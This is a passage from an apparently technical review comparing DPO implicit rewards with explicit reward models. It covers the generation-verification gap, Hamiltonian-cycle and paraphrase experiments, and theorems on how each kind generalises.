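These results don't show whether either kind of model is generally better on public benchmarks. If a developer trains on one of the older datasets in the RM-Bench comparison, a DPO model may well be better at detecting factual errors. The explicit model did better on RMGAP at ranking responses by how well they suit a particular request, but that result comes from only one pair of models.

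### DPO models on current leaderboards

New evidence is arriving slowly because recent benchmarks include few or no DPO models. RMGAP includes two. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more than 20 reward models on long responses, but all are either classifiers or generative judges, which write out a score or a choice. One model in its table has "DPO-RM" in its name, but it is a classifier and doesn't use the implicit reward.

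Allen AI, the institute behind RewardBench, still lists DPO models among the types its code can evaluate. But they take more work to include than classifiers because scoring them requires a reference model. Most leaderboards now mainly compare explicit reward models with one another and with generative judges.

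## Is the gap caused by having to learn to generate answers?

Good answers are often easier to recognise than to produce, and a task where this is true has a generation-verification gap. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, but solving it may take an hour. Computer scientists widely believe that, for many problems, a fast program can check a proposed solution but no fast program can find one.

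An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, whereas a DPO model also generates answers. If the DPO model had to learn to write correct proofs before it could score them accurately, its task would be harder, and it would make more ranking mistakes than an explicit model with the same data and network. This explanation is attractive because it relies only on the formula for the reward.

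### Why the detour through a reward model is puzzling

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the most detailed case for this explanation. They ask why RLHF usually produces better policies than DPO and similar methods that train on a fixed set of pairs. Information theory gives no reason to expect this, because by the data processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can add information about its source. A reward model therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and it may contain less. New responses from the policy don't add any either, because the reward model, not a person, judges them. DPO learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

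Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO are equivalent however few pairs there are, if the reward models and policies can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the optimum. With a reference model, the policy class must also contain the policies that minimise the loss over all possible policies.

They then compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models. The DPO policy and the explicit reward model both started from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries, and both trained on the same 93,000 or so pairs. To represent RLHF, the researchers used a form of online DPO, so the two methods shared a loss and an optimiser. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the DPO loss.

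The table from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones, in per cent.

| Policy | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

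With the same number of training steps, online DPO from the starting model beat one pass of DPO by 6.4 points at 1.4B and 5.9 points at 2.8B. Each win rate comes from 600 posts, so its sampling error is about 2 points. Online DPO's advantage is larger than that, but the difference between its two versions at 2.8B could be due to sampling error.

### Ruling out other explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the advantage.

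| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they add no human judgements |
| DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model | Both methods used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
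| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy when all the training responses came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data | They do, but they are also better on familiar data, which still needs an explanation |

The evidence on varied data is mixed. When one model had written all the responses, online DPO from the starting model only matched ordinary DPO. It did better when it continued from the DPO policy, which gave it additional training. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors may contribute and argue only that none explains the whole gap.

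Their test of generalisation is the most relevant to ranking. They trained an explicit reward model, an ordinary implicit reward, and an implicit reward that used no reference model in training or scoring. On held-out pairs, the explicit model had the lowest loss, followed by the version without a reference model and then the ordinary implicit reward. The loss depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order, so a higher loss doesn't prove that a model ranks less accurately.

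A second test depended only on how each reward model ranked the summaries. Each model picked the best of up to 25 summaries, and GPT-4o judged its choices. As the number of candidates grew, the relative performance of the three models was the same as before.

The explicit model's advantage on familiar data isn't universal, however, since Lin and colleagues found the two approaches about level there.

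### How a simple reward could narrow the search

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is based on the observation that even very large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well on this reward. The whole procedure therefore only has to choose among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to choose among all policies.

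They prove that RLHF finds the policy that best fits the preference pairs among those that are optimal for some simple reward, provided the policy class contains all of these optimal policies. DPO could in principle search the same smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it to that set without learning a reward model first.

They illustrate the difference with a maze. To learn to judge routes, a model only needs to see that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn to walk through the maze, it needs to know the best direction at every junction.

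This seems to conflict with the fact that a policy and its implicit reward determine each other. Swamy and colleagues answer that it is much easier to get the reward from a policy, by taking logarithms of its probabilities, than to get the policy from a reward, which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Like Shi and colleagues, they conclude that DPO has to learn the more complicated of the two, because the value of each token depends on everything that could follow it.

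### Testing the prediction

If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be enough even for a large policy. A 1.4B reward model picked summaries from a 6.9B policy about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. Larger reward models didn't help a 1.4B policy either, while larger policies wrote better summaries. This suggests that judging summaries requires a smaller network than writing them. But larger policies may write better because they learned more during pretraining, rather than because the optimal policy is complex.

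If the explanation is right, online DPO should also lose its advantage when generating answers is no harder than verifying them. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways, both with Pythia 1.4B.

One experiment used two-word summaries, which leave hardly any later tokens to plan for. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. On full summaries, the same extra round had added 9.6 points. However, GPT-4o rather than people supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries, so length wasn't the only change.

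They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden human-written summary. An exact scorer would have to know the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could write it out, so scoring and writing should be about equally hard. Ordinary DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of ordinary DPO 0.358.

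The ROUGE-L result can be explained more simply. A reward model can't predict from a Reddit post which words an unseen person chose, so its scores are probably inaccurate, and training on inaccurate scores shouldn't help much. This explanation is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' account, but it would also hold if the generation-verification gap had no effect on DPO.

In the first version of their paper, they also varied the number of preference pairs, and online DPO led by roughly 10 to 12 points throughout. Their theory predicts that the lead will disappear with unlimited data, and they suggest that the available dataset is far too small for this to happen. A constant lead is therefore consistent with the theory but does little to support it.

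The two-word and ROUGE-L tests support an explanation of why some policies are better than others, but they don't show whether the implicit reward became as accurate as the explicit model at ranking answers when generation became easy. Measuring both ranking accuracies on two-word summaries would be an easy and much more direct test.

### Does DPO need a larger model?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies the argument to implicit rewards. It reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling them apart from poor ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. If so, a network large enough to be a good explicit reward model could be too small to be an equally good implicit one. The failure that Gopalan and colleagues analyse, where no policy in the class can express the true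 reward, is an extreme case of this.

The workshop paper also links slow learning to the language model's large vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare. A function called softmax turns the model's raw scores for these tokens into probabilities, so raising one token's probability lowers the others'. To fix this, the paper proposes removing the softmax and the logarithm from DPO's formula, and it reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective.

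Without the softmax, the scores don't have to form a probability distribution, so the reward model no longer has to be a generator. The improvement is therefore consistent with the idea that having to learn to generate answers causes the gap. But the improvement could also occur because competition between tokens makes the reward hard to train for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of writing good answers.

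Lack of capacity can't explain every gap. In Razin and colleagues' experiments on general chat, both kinds of model ranked more than 99.3% of the training pairs correctly and had a training loss below 0.04. Both had enough capacity to fit their small training set, yet the implicit reward did worse on held-out pairs. Capacity could still matter for small models trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

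### Accurate rewards from a poor generator

Razin and colleagues argue that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. A response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable, so a correct answer can outrank every incorrect one even if the policy will almost never generate it.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Suppose every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt,

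r(correct response) ≥ r(incorrect response) + δ

for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Such a model ranks all these pairs correctly. By the theorem, an implicit reward can be a verifier with margin δ even though

policy(correct) ≤ reference(correct) × exp(δ/β)

where policy(correct) and reference(correct) are the total probabilities that each model gives to all correct responses.

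The proof constructs such a policy by applying the formula for the best policy to a reward of δ for every correct response and 0 for every incorrect one. This multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), then divides all the probabilities by Z so that they sum to one. The implicit rewards of correct and incorrect responses then differ by exactly δ. Because Z is greater than one, no correct response's probability increases by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

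If δ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7. The new policy then answers correctly about once in 370 million attempts, so it is useless as a generator, but its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

But the factor grows quickly with the margin. The next table uses the same β and starting probability. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with the given margin.

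| Margin δ | Loss | exp(δ/β) | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.7 | 1 in 370 million |
| 1 | 0.31 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 485 million | 33% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 11 trillion | 99.99% |

A tiny margin is enough to rank responses correctly, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and a verifier that scores every correct response above every incorrect one by a wide margin is also a good generator. By definition, a margin of at least δ means that the factor by which each correct response's probability grows is at least exp(δ/β) times the factor for any incorrect response, so the odds of a correct answer rise by at least exp(δ/β).

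In practice, wide margins on the training pairs don't guarantee that the policy generates good responses, because the pairs contain only a few of the possible incorrect responses. Probability can move to responses outside the pairs, as it does in likelihood displacement. The policy may then generate those responses instead of correct ones, even though it ranks the training pairs correctly.

The constructed policy also helps to answer Swamy and colleagues' argument about tokens. Before the division by Z, the probability of an unfinished response changes by a factor of

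1 + q × (exp(δ/β) − 1)

where q is the probability that the reference model would complete it correctly. If q is one in a thousand and exp(δ/β) is 2.7, the factor is only 1.002. Early tokens hardly change, and most of the reward comes near the end, when a correct completion has become likely. The policy can therefore check an answer without learning how to start one. With a margin of 2, the same unfinished response would become more than 300,000 times as likely, even after the division by Z. The policy would then have to favour promising beginnings, as a good generator does.

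To study how generation scales with problem size, Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its probability of answering correctly falls no faster than an inverse power of the prompt's length. If the reference model isn't an efficient generator, multiplying its probabilities by a constant won't make it one. An implicit reward can therefore be a verifier for such a task even though its policy isn't an efficient generator.

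### An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues also trained models on a task with a generation-verification gap, because a theorem about what is possible doesn't establish what models will learn in training. The task involved Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. To check a proposed route, you only need to confirm that each step follows a connection in the network, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such routes quickly in all large networks.

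Each prompt listed the connections among ten points. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response used an order that didn't. The researchers trained Pythia-1B once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one, using 1,000 training pairs, 15 passes over the data and β = 0.01, and tested on 200 pairs. They also had the implicit model's policy write one answer to every training and test prompt. The results are averages over three random seeds.

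| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward learned to recognise correct cycles even though its policy never generated one. Networks of eight or twelve points gave similar results, as did other learning rates and values of β. The difference in test accuracy is two or three pairs out of 200, so it isn't good evidence that implicit rewards are better at this task.

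The policy's failure is unsurprising. Only about one in 180,000 random orderings of ten points would trace any particular cycle, and DPO gave the model little direct training in writing valid orderings because both responses in each pair were already valid.

Checking the responses may have been easier than it sounds, though. The networks had about 17 of the 45 possible connections, so a randomly ordered rejected response would contain around six steps with no connection. A model could rank such pairs well by roughly counting the valid steps, without checking every one. Rejected responses with only one invalid step would be a harder test.

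### What remains of the explanation

Theorem 1 and the experiment refute the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate correct answers before it can rank them accurately. They don't rule out the weaker claim that an implicit reward is harder to learn from limited data. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not how many preference pairs training needs to find it. In the Hamiltonian task, 1,000 pairs were enough for both kinds of model. Repeating the experiment with 50, 100 and 200 pairs would show whether the implicit reward model needs more data.

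The refutation also concerns only ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may help explain why RLHF policies outperform DPO policies, which is what Swamy and colleagues set out to explain. The two groups disagree about whether the same gap also makes implicit rewards less accurate.

On more natural tasks, the pattern is roughly the opposite of what the generation explanation predicts. Under that explanation, implicit rewards should struggle in mathematics, a standard example of a subject where checking is easier than solving. But when Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions, the implicit rewards averaged 97.2% on held-out pairs and the explicit models 97.1%. The large gap on familiar data appeared in general chat, where it is less obvious that checking is easier than writing.

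The RewardMATH pairs may have been too easy to show a difference, since both kinds of model scored close to the maximum. The implicit rewards also fell far behind the Bradley-Terry models on mathematics problems from another source. Generating answers to those problems is just as hard, so Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to the implicit rewards' greater dependence on wording.

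## Do implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording?

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording, and that this helps explain why they often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. Explicit reward models score hidden representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit model can therefore apply what it learns about "yes" to "certainly". An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and training that makes "yes" more probable can make "certainly" less probable.

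### What one training step does to an unseen response

Razin and colleagues first work out how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of a new response. To simplify the derivation, they assume that hidden representations stay fixed, so only the last layer learns. This layer is the linear head u in the explicit model and the final matrix in the implicit one. The assumption is plausible, since some competitive reward models use frozen representations.

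In the explicit model, a step with learning rate η adds η × w × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)) to u. Here w is the usual weight, σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)). The reward of the new response is u · h(new), so it changes by

η × w × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

The dot product measures how similar two representations are. The new response's reward rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected response's. Its tokens affect this change only through the representation, so its reward can rise even if it shares no words with the chosen response.

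The implicit model's final matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the representation of the text so far. A training step that makes a token more probable in some context moves its row towards the representation of that context. It also moves every other row away, in proportion to how probable that row's token already was. All contexts share these rows, so the step also changes the probabilities of the tokens in the new response.

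Adding up these effects gives a formula in which every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training pair. Leaving out terms that are negligible at small learning rates, the implicit reward changes by

η × w × β² × (sum of ρ × similarity over the chosen response − sum of ρ × similarity over the rejected response)

Each term in the sums belongs to one token of the new response and one token of the training response. The similarity is the dot product of the representations of the text before each of those tokens. The explicit model has nothing that corresponds to the coefficient ρ, which is

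ρ = match − p(new token | training context) − p(training token | new context) + overlap

The match is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the probability that two tokens sampled from the policy, one in each context, are the same. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2.

Suppose the two contexts have the same next-token probabilities, with 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "sure" and the other 0.3 spread thinly over thousands of tokens. The overlap is then about 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If the training token is "yes", the coefficient depends on the new token like this:

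| New token | Calculation | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "sure" | 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 | −0.45 |
| A word that doesn't fit | 0 − 0 − 0.4 + 0.25 | −0.15 |

If "yes" is in the chosen response, this term raises the reward of a new response with "yes" in that position and lowers the reward of one with "sure". "Sure" loses more reward than a word that doesn't fit the sentence, because it could also fill that position. The effect is stronger when the contexts are more similar. In a rejected response the signs reverse, so a penalty on "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

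These are single terms, and a real response has many, some positive and some negative. The formula shows that an implicit reward can change in the wrong direction when a response is paraphrased, but not how often this happens.

### Training on "Yes" and "No", testing on "Sure" and "Nope"

The difference is easier to see with one-token responses. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training data rank "Yes" above "No". After training, we test whether each model gives "Sure" a higher reward than "Nope". Let η = 0.1 and β = 1, and let both models start with a reward of 0 for every response, so that w = 0.5.

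For the explicit model, u starts at (0, 0). The representations of "Yes" and "No" are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which differ by (2, 0). One step therefore changes u to 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0.1, 0). The rewards in the table below are the dot products of this new u with each representation.

The implicit model computes the probabilities of all four responses from the representation of the prompt alone. If that representation is (1, 1) and these four responses are the only tokens, then with the starting rows in the table, the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "No" 0.2, "Sure" 0.3 and "Nope" 0.1.

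| Response | Representation of prompt and response | Explicit reward after the step | Row before | Row after | Implicit reward after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.10 | (1.00, 0.39) | (1.05, 0.44) | 0.08 |
| No | (−1, 1) | −0.10 | (−0.50, 1.19) | (−0.55, 1.14) | −0.12 |
| Sure | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | (0.90, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.20) | −0.02 |
| Nope | (−0.7, 0.9) | −0.07 | (−0.60, 0.60) | (−0.60, 0.60) | −0.02 |

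Both models now score "Yes" 0.20 higher than "No". The explicit model also scores "Sure" 0.15 higher than "Nope", while the implicit model scores them equally.

The log-probability of "Yes" is its score minus the logarithm of the softmax normaliser, which is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The log-probability of "No" contains the same normaliser, because both tokens follow the same prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the normaliser cancels. The loss therefore involves only the "Yes" and "No" rows of the final matrix, and the step changes only those rows.

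The step raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers the score of "No" by 0.1. Because "Yes" was already more probable, the normaliser grows by about 2%, which subtracts 0.02 from every log-probability. "Sure" and "Nope" therefore lose the same amount of reward, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes".

More training doesn't break the tie, because the rows for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change as long as neither word appears as a training response, however many prompts and steps there are. The rows for "Yes" and "Sure" are similar from the start, so the language model contains information about how the two words are related, but DPO with fixed representations doesn't use it.

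### Theorem 2

Razin and colleagues generalise this example in their Theorem 2, which relies on these assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both models are capable of ranking every training pair correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate, and the reference model is the policy's starting point.

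The test pairs may have any prompts, but their responses must be single tokens that never appear as training responses.

Under these conditions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly, and their loss approaches zero. On the test pairs, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate at every step of training, because every pair is a tie. This holds whatever the hidden representations are.

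The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that u\* ranks correctly, where u\* is the shortest vector for which u\* · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)) is at least 1 on every training pair. In the example, u\* is (0.5, 0), which gives "Sure" a score of 0.4 and "Nope" a score of −0.35.

The explicit model's success therefore depends on how the language model represents "Sure". If it represented "Sure" as more similar to "No" than to "Yes", u\* could put the test pair in the wrong order, which is worse than the implicit reward's tie.

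In the proof, training either model amounts to logistic regression. But the explicit model has a single set of weights trained on every preference pair, while the implicit model has a separate set for each token, trained only on pairs in which that token is one of the two responses.

### New prompts with familiar responses

In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) prove that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts, which seems to conflict with Theorem 2. Their conditions are much like that theorem's, in that they also train only the final matrix and use one-token responses, but the responses in their test data are the same ones used in training.

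Their motivating example comes from Anthropic's Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. In the data for training a risk-averse persona, the preferred answer is "Yes" after a statement about playing it safe and "No" after one about enjoying large risks. The trained model should then answer "Yes" to a new statement about wanting secure, low-risk investments.

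In their formula, the effect of a training pair on a new pair is proportional to the similarity between the representations of the two prompts, multiplied by a factor that depends on whether the pairs share responses. This factor is 2 if the pairs have the same chosen and the same rejected response, −2 if these are swapped, and 0 if all four responses differ.

Suppose the new statement about secure investments has a similarity of 0.8 to the cautious training statement and 0.1 to the risky one. The cautious statement contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 towards preferring "Yes", and the risky one contributes −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. The total is positive, so the model learns the right answer from the meaning of the prompt. If the new pair used "Sure" and "Nope" instead, both contributions would be 0.

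The two theorems are therefore compatible. In this simplified setting, an implicit reward generalises across prompts through their representations, but it can't generalise to tokens that weren't responses in training.

Im and Li's theorem assumes that the prompts form K pairs of clusters. Each pair represents one concept, such as risk aversion, and each cluster supplies Q training examples. If the clusters are tight enough and meet some further conditions, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

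2 × K × Q² × exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

This simplified bound is very loose. Even with a single concept, it falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. The paper also gives a tighter bound, but the reasoning about shared responses is more useful here than the numerical bound.

Their experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on fixed representations. They trained all the parameters of a Llama 2 model on 1 to 16 personas. The reward margin on new statements grew during training, and grew faster with fewer personas.

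Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case. For chatbots this is surely right, since two people rarely get the same answer word for word. But a new answer still consists mostly of common words that also occur in the training responses, so real data lie somewhere between the cases the two theorems cover. For longer responses, Im and Li derive a formula that involves the same quantities as ρ, but they don't prove a guarantee.

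### Testing paraphrases on real models

Razin and colleagues then tested the prediction on real language models, with longer responses and without freezing any part of the model. They used 80 prompts about agreeableness from the same Persona dataset for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and randomly assigned one of each to every prompt. The agreeing response was always labelled as chosen. For the test, they also wrote two paraphrases for each side.

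| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", followed by "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", followed by "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrased | "My response would be", followed by "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", followed by "not really" or "nope" |

They trained explicit and implicit models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Each run made 50 passes over the data, and the implicit models used β = 0.01. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and three random seeds.

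| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | Test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

Both models rank every pair correctly when the prompts are new but the responses are familiar, in line with Im and Li's theorem. When the responses change, the explicit model still ranks every pair correctly, but the implicit one ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. Lower and higher learning rates and values of β give similar results.

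The explicit model's success also agrees with Theorem 2. Before any training, the researchers computed u\* from the language models' representations and applied it to the paraphrases. It ranked all of them correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% in the base models, so the representations already contained the information needed to recognise the paraphrases.

The researchers also tried a reward model that takes the prompt and response, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct. Its reward is the probability that the next token is "Yes". This model also scored perfectly on the paraphrases, even though its reward is a token probability from the same softmax as in DPO, so token probabilities are not a problem in themselves. The likelier cause is that an implicit reward scores the response's tokens as output, while the other two kinds of model take the whole response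 as input. This comparison is slightly less controlled than the main one, because the question-based model used a different loss.

### Why the score fell below chance

If DPO had taught the model nothing about the paraphrases, it would have scored about 50%. A score of 2% means that training pushed the rewards in the wrong direction.

Razin and colleagues explain this with the coefficient ρ. "Certainly" and "yes" fit into similar contexts, so raising the reward of "yes" can lower that of "certainly". Similarly, lowering the reward of "no" can raise that of "nope". Both effects favour the disagreeing paraphrase, "nope". But the formula has many other terms, and some have the opposite effect. "No" could also follow "My response would be", so a penalty on "no" might raise the reward of "certainly" too. The theory therefore allows a score below 50% but doesn't predict one.

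A simpler explanation may be the first word of each response. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses and none of the chosen ones, so the implicit model is directly trained to penalise "My" as a first word. Only the prompt precedes the first token, so its context is as close to training as it can be. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which no training response uses as its first word. If the first token dominated the sum, the implicit reward would get every paraphrased pair wrong, whatever the model had learned about "yes" and "certainly".

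This explanation is an inference from the list of responses, but swapping the openings would be an easy way to check it. The test would then compare "I lean toward certainly" with "My response would be nope". If the implicit reward ranked these pairs correctly, the first word would be responsible.

Either explanation supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on wording, since a preference against "My" is extremely superficial. But if the first word explains the result, the experiment is much weaker evidence that DPO systematically lowers the rewards of synonyms.

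The 2% also rests on fewer independent observations than the number of prompts suggests. Two paraphrases on each side make at most four pairs, and agreement is always the right answer, so a model can ignore the statement. A model that ranks one of these pairs wrongly will probably do so for almost every prompt. The explicit model's 100% has the same weakness. An experiment with hundreds of differently worded responses, in which the right answer depended on the statement, would give a much better estimate of how often each approach fails.

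### Two other possible causes

Two other differences between explicit and implicit rewards could cause the gap. An implicit reward depends on the reference model and on the representations of unfinished responses. Those representations could be misleading because the beginning of a response may not reveal what the full response will mean.

To test both ideas, Razin and colleagues trained four reward models on UltraFeedback, all from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

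- an ordinary explicit model;
- an explicit model that applies its linear head to the average representation over all positions in the response;
- an ordinary implicit reward;
- an implicit reward without a reference model.

Both explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated responses than both implicit ones. This counts against two explanations for the gap. If unfinished responses caused it, the averaging explicit model should have done as badly as the implicit rewards, and if the reference model caused it, removing the reference should have closed it.

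The researchers point out a limit of the test of unfinished responses. In some tasks the last token can reverse the meaning of everything before it, and in those tasks the earlier representations might still do harm. They also ran only one test of each possible cause, on one language model, although with three random seeds.

The one-token example suggests why removing the reference model doesn't help. Without it, the rewards before training would be log 0.3 for "Sure" and log 0.1 for "Nope", so "Sure" would score 1.1 higher. Training on the preference data would leave this margin unchanged, because both log-probabilities always change by the same amount. The tie would disappear, but only because the language model already gave "Sure" a higher probability before training.

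### When the representations can change

Real training changes the hidden representations as well as the last layer. Razin and colleagues note that this adds terms to their formula that are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture. They trained all the parameters in their experiments, and argue from the results that these terms don't cancel the effect of wording.

However, the terms can matter a great deal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues study a simplified model in which training adjusts each hidden representation directly. A training step on "Yes" and "No" then moves the prompt's representation along the difference between the rows for those two tokens. Any other token whose row points in a similar direction also gains, even if it never appears in the training data.

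In the worked example, the row for "Yes" minus the row for "No" is (1.50, −0.80), so the prompt's representation moves by 0.05 times this vector. This raises the score of "Sure" by 0.06 and lowers the score of "Nope" by 0.07. The implicit reward now ranks the test pair correctly by a margin of 0.13, nearly as large as the explicit model's 0.15 with fixed representations. The exact tie in Theorem 2 therefore depends on freezing the representations.

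Whether this helps depends on the rows of the final matrix. A token's row often reflects its meaning, so moving from "No" towards "Yes" should usually make "Sure" more probable. But if the chosen and rejected tokens are close in meaning, subtracting one row from the other can leave a direction that has little to do with either. The paper uses this to explain why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

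The tie also depends on responses being one token long. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected texts have different contexts after the first token where they differ, so their normalisers no longer cancel and every row of the final matrix moves a little. Unseen tokens can then gain or lose reward, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

The theorem is best read as an extreme case that isolates one mechanism. Experiments have to show whether that mechanism matters in ordinary training. The Persona test is striking but narrow, but implicit rewards were also less accurate in broader tests on chat and mathematics when the wording changed.

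### Explicit models are sensitive to wording too

*Reward Auditor* later tests how rewording affects 26 published reward models, including 21 classifiers and two DPO models. It measures a model's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better, before and after a change to the text. On the chat prompts from RM-Bench, replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly reduced confidence for 17 of the 21 classifiers, and translating the responses into another language significantly reduced it for 18.

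Of the two DPO models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct lost confidence significantly under both changes, while Tülu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant loss under either. The Tülu result is hard to reconcile with the claim that every implicit reward fails when the wording changes.

These results are only indirect evidence of how the two approaches differ, because the models' training data don't match. A model can also lose confidence without changing its ranking. But the results show that scoring a response from its hidden representation doesn't by itself make a reward model robust to rewording.

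Theorem 2 is consistent with this, since its guarantee that an explicit model will generalise holds only if the representations separate good responses from bad ones in the new wording. The three classifiers that showed no significant loss under either change are the three largest, with 27 to 34 billion parameters. Larger language models' representations may depend less on word choice, but two of these three classifiers come from the same family, so their training data could be the reason instead.

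## Which kinds of unfamiliar data favour each approach?

Explicit reward models rank responses more accurately when the wording changes but the task stays the same. Implicit rewards have done better on code after training on other kinds of data. They have also done better on one mathematics test, but a flaw in that test makes the result hard to trust. Most of this evidence comes from one set of experiments on six small language models.

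### Six language models, seven test sets

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2B), Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 3B) and Llama 3 (1B, 3B and 8B). They used 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback in some runs and 1,000 from RewardMATH in others. They made five passes over the data in each run and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then tested all the models on the same seven sets of 200 pairs.

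Three of those sets are versions of the UltraFeedback test set in which GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 faithful, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the 400 as doubtful. Changes in meaning therefore can't explain much of the results that follow.

The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six language models.

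| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | 10.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 | 6.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 | −9.9 |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 | −0.1 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 | −1.2 |

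The explicit models score higher on average under both token-level shifts and lower under both domain shifts, but some of these averages combine very different results from individual test sets.

| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
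| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
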